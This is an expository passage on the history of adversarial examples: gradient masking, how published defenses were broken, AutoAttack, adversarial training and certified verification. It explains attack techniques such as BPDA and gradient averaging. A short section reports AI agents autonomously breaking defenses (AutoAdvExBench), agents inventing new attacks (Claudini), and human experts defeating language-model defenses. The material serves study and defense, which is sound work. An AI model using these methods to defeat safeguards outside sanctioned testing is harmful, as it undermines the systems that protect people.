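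Against an attacker with full knowledge, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Another 2017 paper, *Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed that combining several weak detectors did not produce a strong one.

### Gradient masking

Distillation had failed because it hid the gradient and left the adversarial examples in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) asked how common this defect was. Nine of the defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading deep learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of these relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits each defense's designers had set for the attacker.

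They described three ways in which a defense can hide its gradients, and a method for getting past each.

Some defenses include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel to one of a few values. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Many such steps are meant to clean an image without changing it much, so that the cleaned image g(x) is close to x. The attacker runs the whole defense to get its output, but calculates the gradient as if g had done nothing:

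∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f, evaluated at g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

Other defenses use randomness. One might resize an image by a random amount before classifying it, so that the gradient from any one run is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, just as Athalye had averaged over rotations of the cat.

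The third group puts an image through a long loop of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker describes the image with different variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged, and calculates the gradient without going through the loop.

After these attacks, six of the seven defenses had an accuracy between 0 and 9 percent, and the seventh had 55 percent. The two defenses that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. The better of them kept 47 percent accuracy on small color photographs, about what its designers had claimed.

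Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a researcher suspect gradient masking:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails, although it could replace the image entirely.
- Random guessing near an image finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
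- A larger epsilon does not make the attack more successful.

Each of these means that the attack is weaker than it should be, so the robust accuracy it measures is too high. But according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient proof that a defense was sound, although it misses some cases of masking, particularly in defenses that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete.

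### Thirteen more, and a standard test

Researchers responded to these failures by testing their defenses more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tried an adaptive attack on their own defense in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether the more careful testing had helped, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from recent machine learning conferences and got past all of them. In most cases they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model.

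Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses for variety, so the result does not give a failure rate for all published defenses. But they chose them before knowing which would fail, and all thirteen had passed peer review. They told each defense's designers about the attacks beforehand, and every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

None of the thirteen breaks required a new technique. Many designers had tested their defenses with an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense, without changing it to suit their own. Others had used a loss that did not measure what they wanted, so even maximizing it perfectly could have missed adversarial examples. One defense masked gradients on purpose. It kept only the k largest values at each layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to an image could switch many values on or off and change the output abruptly.

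Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the same project, gives three reasons why such papers kept appearing. Testing a defense is difficult, especially for people with no training in security. Each major machine learning conference received fifty to a hundred defense papers and had too few reviewers who knew how to check them, so some bad ones got through by luck. Designers also had no incentive to test thoroughly, because someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Carlini adds that reviewers tended to reject modest papers that claimed protection only against a limited attacker, which favored the sweeping claims most likely to be false.

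Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. But the following month, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that automated part of the work. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a designer cannot accidentally weaken them by choosing a poor step size. Three follow gradients, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein found that some attacks failed badly on certain models, but at least one always worked well.

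AutoAttack made robustness scores comparable, and by 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to rank more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and Croce and Hein described it as a complement to adaptive attacks.

### A defense undone by a minus sign

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre, which filters noise out of an input before a network classifies it. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on small color photographs from 29 percent to 11 percent.

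In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that some of the results reported for Sabre were impossible. One was an accuracy of about 93 percent against an attacker who could change each pixel by half of its full range. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so no classifier can do better than guess. A mistake in the code that tested the defense caused these results. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, but the designers had applied BPDA anyway, which replaced it with a much worse one. When Carlini removed BPDA by editing one line, Sabre's accuracy fell below 5 percent on handwritten digits and to zero on color photographs.

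Sabre's designers accepted this result and released a second version of the code, with a rounding step that the published paper had not mentioned. They had written their own gradient for the step, and it pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini broke this version too. The third version rounded its inputs without any usable gradient, and Carlini broke it on the day of its release. The fourth removed the rounding. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on it, accuracy rose to 100 percent, although an attack should lower it. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 4 percent. In a demonstration during the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Sabre classified 92 percent of unaltered images correctly and about 5 percent under the attack with the added minus sign.

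Sabre's designers replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input. They had left attacks aimed at Sabre itself for future work, and they considered gradient-free attacks to be outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can calculate a gradient can also ignore it, and that hundreds of earlier defenses could already withstand a fixed list of attacks. The designers did not check the adversarial examples that Carlini sent them after the fourth break.

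Sabre was the second defense in two years that the conference had accepted despite clear signs of a flawed evaluation. Security specialists reviewed both papers, so machine learning researchers' lack of security training can't be the only explanation for the cycle.

### Automating the breaks

An expert can break one of these defenses fairly quickly. In the same talk, Carlini says it takes about two days to tell whether a defense for image classifiers works. He contrasts this with ordinary software, which has no gradient to follow, so people have to find the bugs one at a time.

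*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI systems can break defenses on their own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years to a large preprint server and found 1,652 that seemed to propose or discuss defenses. They narrowed these to 211 clearly different defenses with public code, but most of the code no longer ran. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which the researchers added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course. An AI agent has to write a program that alters 1,000 images within a stated epsilon, and it succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half of its normal level. In four stages, the agent gets the defense to run, makes it possible to calculate a gradient, tries the fast gradient sign method, and extends this to a multi-step attack.

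In the first version of the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the course defenses but only 13 percent of the real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real ones, breaking 21 percent. Most failures came in the first two stages, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow. The version of *AutoAdvExBench* presented at a conference later in 2025 reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30 percent of the real defenses, and that several agents together broke 37 percent.

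Other researchers have since automated the invention of attacks. *Claudini*, a 2026 study of language models, gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attack methods and a fixed computing budget. The agents devised new methods that worked better than the existing ones.

Old mistakes have recurred in newer defenses. Some use an image-generating model to remove perturbations before classification. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that their apparent robustness collapses when the attacker calculates the gradient correctly and averages over enough random runs, the remedies Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds a similar problem with defenses for language models. Designers usually test them on old lists of harmful prompts or with generic attacks that use little computation, and human experts still get past them.

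### Voice commands, eyeglasses and stop signs

The attacks described so far alter a digital file. Several teams set out to show that attacks could also work through a camera or a microphone. By 2016 researchers, Carlini and Wagner among them, had made recordings that a speech recognition system recognized as commands but that people heard as noise. Carlini and Wagner suggested that such a recording, hidden in a video, might make a nearby phone open a malicious web page. They added that these recordings were not strictly adversarial examples because they did not resemble any harmless original. The recordings would, however, qualify under the broader definition that Gilmer and colleagues later proposed.

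In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues at Google printed adversarial images, photographed them, and found that many still fooled a classifier. The same year, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University printed patterned eyeglass frames that caused a face recognition system to mistake the wearer for someone else. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, causing a classifier to label it a speed limit sign. The frames and stickers had to work from different angles and distances, so the researchers optimized each pattern over many photographs. These demonstrations gave later papers a concrete danger to cite in their introductions, regardless of whether real attackers would use such methods.

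Shared software made the experiments easier to repeat. In 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow started CleverHans, a free library of tested code for the standard attacks. Carlini and Wagner used its version of Papernot's attack as a baseline after making it 50 times faster. A University of Tübingen group that studied human and machine vision released Foolbox in 2017. A designer could then test a defense against a dozen published attacks in an afternoon. This made comparisons fairer, but it also made it easy to run many similar attacks and skip the adaptive attack.

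### What came from computer security, and what did not

Several of the field's habits come from computer security. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. Carlini and Wagner applied this rule to defenses, and by 2020 most designers at least tried to follow it. The explicit threat model also came from security, in part directly through the malware paper of 2013. Researchers also took from security the custom of publishing a break as a result in its own right, and of warning the designers first, which Tramèr and colleagues call "responsible disclosure". Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested in 2017 because no code was available, so they also pressed designers to release their code.

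Researchers outside security also broke defenses. The four lead researchers on the 2020 study included Wieland Brendel, who was at Tübingen, and Aleksander Mądry, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT. AutoAttack came from a machine learning group. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one defense, PixelDefend, to 9 percent, and Uesato and colleagues, whose motive was safety, got a similar result the same year with a different attack.

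Researchers outside security also designed many of the defenses. The nine from 2018 and the thirteen from 2020 all appeared at machine learning conferences, and Carlini describes their designers as often coming from machine learning. Security researchers designed some of the broken defenses too, including defensive distillation and Sabre, which appeared at security conferences.

The few papers that broke defenses had far more influence than their number suggests. Carlini worked on all the large re-evaluations described here, and Wagner on two. Such papers had broken about thirty defenses by 2025, while the *AutoAdvExBench* search found about 1,650 papers that might concern defenses, including some false matches. Most of the growth in this part of the field therefore came from people proposing defenses. The security researchers kept the problem open by showing that the proposed defenses did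 not work, and they set the standard that later proposals had to meet.

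## Adversarial training

Adversarial training held up better than any other early defense. In Athalye and colleagues' 2018 tests, the only two defenses that did not mask gradients were both based on it. The trainer generates new adversarial examples against the model as it learns, and trains the model to label them correctly. Most later versions build on a method that a group at MIT published in 2017, after simpler versions had failed.

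### Training on one-step examples

Szegedy's team had suggested training networks on adversarial examples, but only the fast gradient sign method was quick enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to make fresh ones at every training step. They minimized the average of the loss on each image and the loss on its altered copy:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y).

On handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random changes of the same size only cut that rate to 86.2 percent, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the changes adversarially. Goodfellow and colleagues presented the method largely as a regularizer, a way to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. It also lowered the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent.

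The 17.9 percent figure came from the same one-step attack that they had used in training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, also tested adversarial training against a different attack. They trained Inception v3, the network in the guacamole example, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced half the images in each batch with one-step adversarial examples. With an epsilon of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 27.2 to 74.5 percent, and clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) fell by less than a point. When the attack took ten small steps instead of one large one, the adversarially trained network got 3.0 percent of the images right, compared with 1.8 percent for an ordinary network.

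Some of the networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained classified adversarial examples more accurately than the original images. The fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, and the networks had learned to recognize the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking and avoided it by using an attack that ignores the correct label. Even then, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the robustness that networks gained from one-step training came mainly from gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy, training on multi-step examples, but saw no benefit and suggested that much larger networks might be needed.

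### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by defining what a robust network would have to achieve. They wrote the goal as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of permitted perturbations, in this case those that change no pixel by more than ε, and E is the average over images x with correct labels y. The inner problem is the attacker's, which is to find the perturbation in S that gives the network the highest loss on a particular image. The outer problem is the trainer's, which is to find parameters θ that make this highest loss as low as possible on average. Uesato and colleagues later used the same average, under the name adversarial risk, in their safety argument. If a trainer could bring it almost to zero, practically no permitted perturbation would fool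 the network, whatever method the attacker used to find one. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them from 1939.

One-step training solves the inner problem crudely, by treating the loss as linear. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) instead. For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Start at a random point near the image: x′ ← x + δ, with each value in δ drawn at random between −ε and ε.
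2. Take a small step that raises the loss: x′ ← x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ′ L(θ, x′, y)).
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved too far: x′ ← clip(x′, x − ε, x + ε).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Train the network on the result: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x′, y).

Steps 1 to 4 are the PGD attack, which researchers also use by itself to test defenses. Step 3 is the "projection". Step 5 is ordinary training, where η sets the size of the parameter update.

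Step 5 treats the adversarial example as fixed, although changing the network also changes which perturbation is worst. By Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, the step still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and x′ maximizes it exactly. Neither condition holds for these networks, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily anyway.

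### A hundred thousand restarts

The loss has many separate peaks across the possible perturbations, and PGD climbs one near its starting point. If a few peaks were far higher than the rest, a network trained on the lower ones would still be vulnerable. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 20 random points around the same image. The loss leveled off after a few steps, at a similar height each time. For a handful of images, they used 100,000 starting points each, and the final losses fell within a narrow range. The peaks were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, so PGD was finding many different adversarial examples that raised the loss by about the same amount.

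Mądry and colleagues conjectured that if a network withstands PGD, it will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. They compared this to modern cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with a realistic amount of computing power.

The restarts do not prove the conjecture. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a much higher peak could exist in a region so small that random starting points miss it. They also checked only some networks and images, and an attacker does not have to use gradients.

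### Larger networks

Training against PGD works only if the network is large enough. Suppose a straight line separates points of two classes on a page, and an attacker can move each point anywhere within a square that extends ε from it in every direction. The line will probably cut through some of the squares, and keeping every square on the correct side takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task well with ordinary training. For color photographs, the group made a standard network ten times wider.

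They tested the method on two standard image collections. For MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, they set epsilon at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network classified 98.8 percent of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3 percent under the strongest white-box attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. For CIFAR-10, which consists of small color photographs in ten classes, they set epsilon at 8/255. The network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered photographs correctly and 45.8 percent under 20 steps of PGD. Testing with only the fast gradient sign method would have given a robust accuracy of 56.1 percent. When the adversarial examples were made for an ordinary network, the robust network classified about 86 percent correctly, nearly as many as without an attack.

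Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited other researchers to attack both networks. The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. The RobustBench leaderboard lists the method's robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 44.0 percent, less than two points below the original figure. This supports the conjecture about PGD, since AutoAttack relies mostly on gradients.

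### An optimization paper with a security introduction

Mądry and colleagues were theorists who specialized in optimization and algorithms, but they open their introduction with the use of classifiers in "security-critical systems", and list driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection. In the next paragraph they add a scientific reason, saying that adversarial examples show that networks do not learn the underlying concepts robustly.

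Mądry and colleagues give security as a motive, but little of their paper depends on it. They never say what an attacker would gain by altering a photograph. They chose the permitted perturbations to represent changes that people would consider insignificant, which is useful for comparing networks with human vision but does not describe what a criminal could do. Their comparison with cryptography and their public challenge do resemble security practice. Their funding came from the US National Science Foundation and from Google and Sloan fellowships. The paper would count as security research if classified by its stated motives, but as optimization or machine learning if classified by its authors' fields.

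### What adversarial training costs

Every step of the attack requires another gradient calculation through the whole network. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. The first use of PGD training on ImageNet, described in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), required 53 machines with one graphics processor each. Researchers have since found faster methods. Three CIFAR-10 methods that RobustBench lists as focused on fast training have robust accuracies of 43 to 45 percent, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' original method.

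Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Under the usual l-infinity limits, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half the models, Bunzel had only a similar design to compare with. Excluding these models reduces the CIFAR-100 figure to 14.0 and barely changes the others. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design.

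Zhang and colleagues give an example in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the correct label alternates between A and B in stripes of width ε. A classifier that reproduces the stripes is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can move a point by ε can always reach the next stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always answers "A" is right only half the time, but no attack can change its answer. Photographs of cats and trucks are not interleaved this finely, and people recognize both under perturbations of this size. The example therefore does not show how much of the accuracy lost on real photographs is unavoidable.

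Overfitting is another drawback. Engineers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images keeps improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training can instead reduce robust accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8 percent partway through training and then fell to 48.6 percent, even as it continued to rise on the training images. On ImageNet it fell from 37.3 to 14.5 percent. They tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and none by itself did significantly better than stopping early.

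Adversarial training also gives much less protection against perturbations that the trainer did not include. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained with one fixed epsilon became robust only to that epsilon. Mądry and colleagues' digit network lost accuracy sharply when they raised epsilon a little above 0.3. Protection can also depend on how perturbations are measured. *Auto-ART* describes tests of ten RobustBench models in which the attacker could use several measures of size, not just the l-infinity limit. The average gap in the worst case was 23.5 points.

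### Better objectives, more data and larger scale

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a new training objective, called TRADES, which lets the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Mądry and colleagues' method trains only on altered images. TRADES minimizes

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the network's prediction for the original image and x′ ranges over the permitted alterations. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the other penalizes any change in the prediction under attack. On a small network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5 to 50.6 percent and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3 to 81.7 percent. On a larger network, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 56.6 percent, compared with 47.0 percent for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same kind of attack. It also won a 2018 competition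 with about 2,000 submissions.

Much of this gain came from stopping training early. Rice and colleagues found that the TRADES result relied on a version of the network saved before training had finished. When they stopped Mądry and colleagues' method at its best point, it did just as well. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent improvements in training algorithms.

Extra data produced more lasting gains. Ludwig Schmidt, one of Mądry's coauthors, and others had studied a simple mathematical model in which robust classification requires many more examples than ordinary classification. If n₀ examples are enough for reasonable clean accuracy with d input values, reasonable robust accuracy requires roughly n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀) examples. Carmon, Raghunathan, Schmidt and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the additional examples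 in this model do not need labels. The intuition is that robustness mostly requires a network's answer to stay the same near each image, and a trainer can encourage this without knowing the right answer.

To test the idea, Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 unlabeled photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10. They used an ordinary classifier to predict the labels, then trained a new network on all the images with the TRADES objective. Robust accuracy rose from 55.4 to 62.5 percent, and clean accuracy rose by almost five points. In a similar test on photographs of house numbers, using the true labels instead of the predicted ones added at most one point. Carmon and colleagues name three other groups, including one led by Uesato, that were independently exploring the same approach at the same time, so no single group can claim much counterfactual credit for it.

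*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports 65.9 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 6.35 points above the previous best. The gains came from larger networks, a smoother activation function, averaging the parameters over training, and extra unlabeled photographs. RobustBench lists a network of the same design, trained without the extra photographs, at 57.1 percent.

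Researchers generated new images when suitable photographs ran short. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes training on images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. With enough of these images, overfitting largely disappeared and the network performed best at the end of training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million generated images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), or 6,000 for every photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives RobustBench's scores for the main steps.

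| Year | Source | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* | unlabeled photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
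| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

### The plateau

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 22 points between 2017 and October 2020, but by only 8 in the next three and a half years. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalls feeling optimistic in 2020, when the best scores seemed to be rising linearly and on course to reach about 90 percent by the time of the talk. The scores flattened despite more than nine thousand papers. Carlini suggests that researchers may have made the problem too hard by assuming an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change any pixel.

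The CIFAR-10 record has not changed since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. A later entry added a filtering step to that network and scored 75.3 percent under AutoAttack. RobustBench's organizers also accept results from adaptive attacks, to discourage defenses tailored to AutoAttack (*RobustBench*). An attack using BPDA cut the new entry's score to 73.1 percent, below that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench still ranks a 2023 method first, with 42.7 percent.

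Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked whether more computing could close the gap. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This estimate is rough because it assumes the formula holds for almost a billion times more computing than their best network used.

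They also showed people images that had fooled their best network. People's accuracy on attacked images was also only about 90 percent, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their labels. People in the study no longer recognized one altered horse as a horse, for example. The study was small, but it suggests that a perfect score is not a sensible target and that the best network trails people by about 16 points rather than 26.

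Researchers are still refining the method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a version that gives the attacker and the trainer separate objectives. It does better than competing methods at the end of training, when overfitting is usually worst. The paper's attack gives almost the same scores as AutoAttack on the leading models, with far fewer steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of five points on a small CIFAR-10 network, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

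Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation for the slow progress. They repeatedly started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was at least 90 percent confident that the image showed, for example, a cat. They then measured how many independent directions the generated images varied in. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and for an ordinary network the generated images varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. The images that such a network confidently labels "cat" therefore fill so much of the space that any photograph is close to one of them.

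Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer of these directions, but even the most robust had far more than real photographs do. The correlation fits the explanation but doesn't show that reducing their number would make a network robust. Salvatore and colleagues present the problem as one of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and recommend adversarial examples as a "warmup problem" for that field.

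## Certified defenses

An adversarially trained network that has withstood particular attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example from a small network in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD on an image of an 8 for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, with an epsilon of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network still labeled the worst result an 8. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network label the image a 2.

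A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within epsilon of an image makes the network misclassify it. Let f be the network's score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct one, so that an attack succeeds if it makes f positive. The value of f that an attack reaches is a lower bound on the maximum of f within epsilon of the image. A certificate provides an upper bound on that maximum. If the upper bound is below zero for every wrong label, no attack within epsilon can succeed.

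Researchers usually report the certified error, which is the share of test images that lack such a proof, including those the network misclassifies without any attack. The true worst-case error lies between the error under the best known attack and the certified error. A wide gap is hard to interpret because, as Richard Zhang (2020) points out in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, a poor certificate for a network that resists attacks could mean that the proof method is too conservative or that the network has an undiscovered weakness. Exact methods avoid this ambiguity because they either prove that an image is safe or produce an adversarial example, but they are slow. Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify a safe image.

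### Checking every case

Many networks use simple units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged (on) and turn negative numbers into zero (off). If the set of units that are on is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard software can find its maximum quickly. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to skip most of these patterns. They adapted a type of solver from formal verification, the field that proves that software and hardware meet their specifications. To prove that a network has some property, the solver searches for an input that violates it:

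1. It writes the network and the violation as a list of constraints, with two variables for each ReLU, one for the number going in and one for the number coming out.
2. It starts with values that satisfy the network's linear equations but may break other constraints.
3. It repairs the broken constraints one at a time, although each repair can break others.
4. After repairing the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and another with it off. It abandons any case that leads to a contradiction.

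The property holds if every case ends in a contradiction, and fails if the solver finds values that satisfy every constraint. Katz and colleagues found that the solver often had to split on only about 10 percent of the units.

Reluplex's developers tested it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes in the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and advises one of them to stay on course or to turn. Engineers were considering the networks, which occupy less than 3 megabytes, as a replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad answer in situations that were not simulated. Reluplex proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise an aircraft to stay on course in certain situations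 where another is directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the lookup table.

Katz and colleagues then checked one of the networks for adversarial examples around five inputs. For one input, the solver took 24 seconds to find an adversarial example within an l-infinity distance of 0.05, and about ten minutes to prove there was none within 0.025. For another, it took four hours to prove there was none within 0.1. They call robustness to such inputs "a safety consideration", and they mention no attacker in their account of the aircraft system. They were concerned, as aviation engineers ordinarily are, that a component might fail in a rare situation, and this concern had nothing to do with advanced AI.

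They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so any exact method is likely to need exponential time on the hardest cases. The solver's proofs had a small gap because it used rounded arithmetic to save time. It monitored the rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never affected an answer.

The method soon reached security researchers. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Carlini worked with three of the Reluplex researchers to find the smallest adversarial perturbations for ten images on a 72-unit version of Mądry and colleagues' digit network. Exact methods have since become much faster, partly because they now run on graphics processors and use quick conservative bounds to eliminate cases. Researchers are still building on the original algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

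### From a linear bound to a semidefinite one

Training a network to be provably robust requires a certificate at every training step, so the calculation has to be fast. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, whose 2018 paper combined several motives, began with the one case in which an exact answer is easy. For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x, where w is the difference between the two labels' weights. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the highest value an attacker can reach is

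f(x) + ε · ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. This is the sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples. An image is safe if the correct label leads by more than ε · ‖w‖₁.

In a neural network, the gradient ∇f takes the place of w, but it changes as the attacker moves. Using only the gradient at the original image gives the estimate behind the fast gradient sign method. That estimate can be far too low, particularly when a defense has flattened the gradient there. To get a true upper bound, Raghunathan and colleagues used the largest gradient anywhere in the permitted region:

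f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f(x′)‖₁, where x′ ranges over all inputs within ε of x.

Finding this maximum is still too hard for networks in general, but it is easier for a network with one hidden layer, which computes f(x) = v·σ(Wx). Here W and v are the weights of the two layers, and σ is the ReLU or a similar function. The gradient depends on the image only through the slope of σ at each hidden unit, which for a ReLU is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore let these slopes take any values s between 0 and 1, even combinations that no permitted image would produce. The largest gradient is then at most

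max tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s, with each entry of t between −1 and 1,

where t represents the direction in which the attacker pushes each pixel.

This resembles a famous hard problem called MAXCUT, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson had found a good approximation to it, and Raghunathan and colleagues borrowed their approach. One first rescales s to run from −1 to 1 and puts 1, t and s into a single list of numbers, y. The quantity to maximize depends only on the products of pairs of entries in y, so one can search over tables of products instead. What makes the problem hard is that the table has to come from a single list of numbers. The relaxation drops this requirement. It treats each entry as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, no longer than 1, and replaces the product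 of two entries with a measure of how far their arrows point the same way. The resulting tables are called positive semidefinite matrices, and efficient algorithms can search them. The final bound is

f(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩,

where M is a table built from the network's weights, P ranges over the permitted tables, and ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Since the search now covers more possibilities than before, the maximum can only be too high, and the error is always on the safe side.

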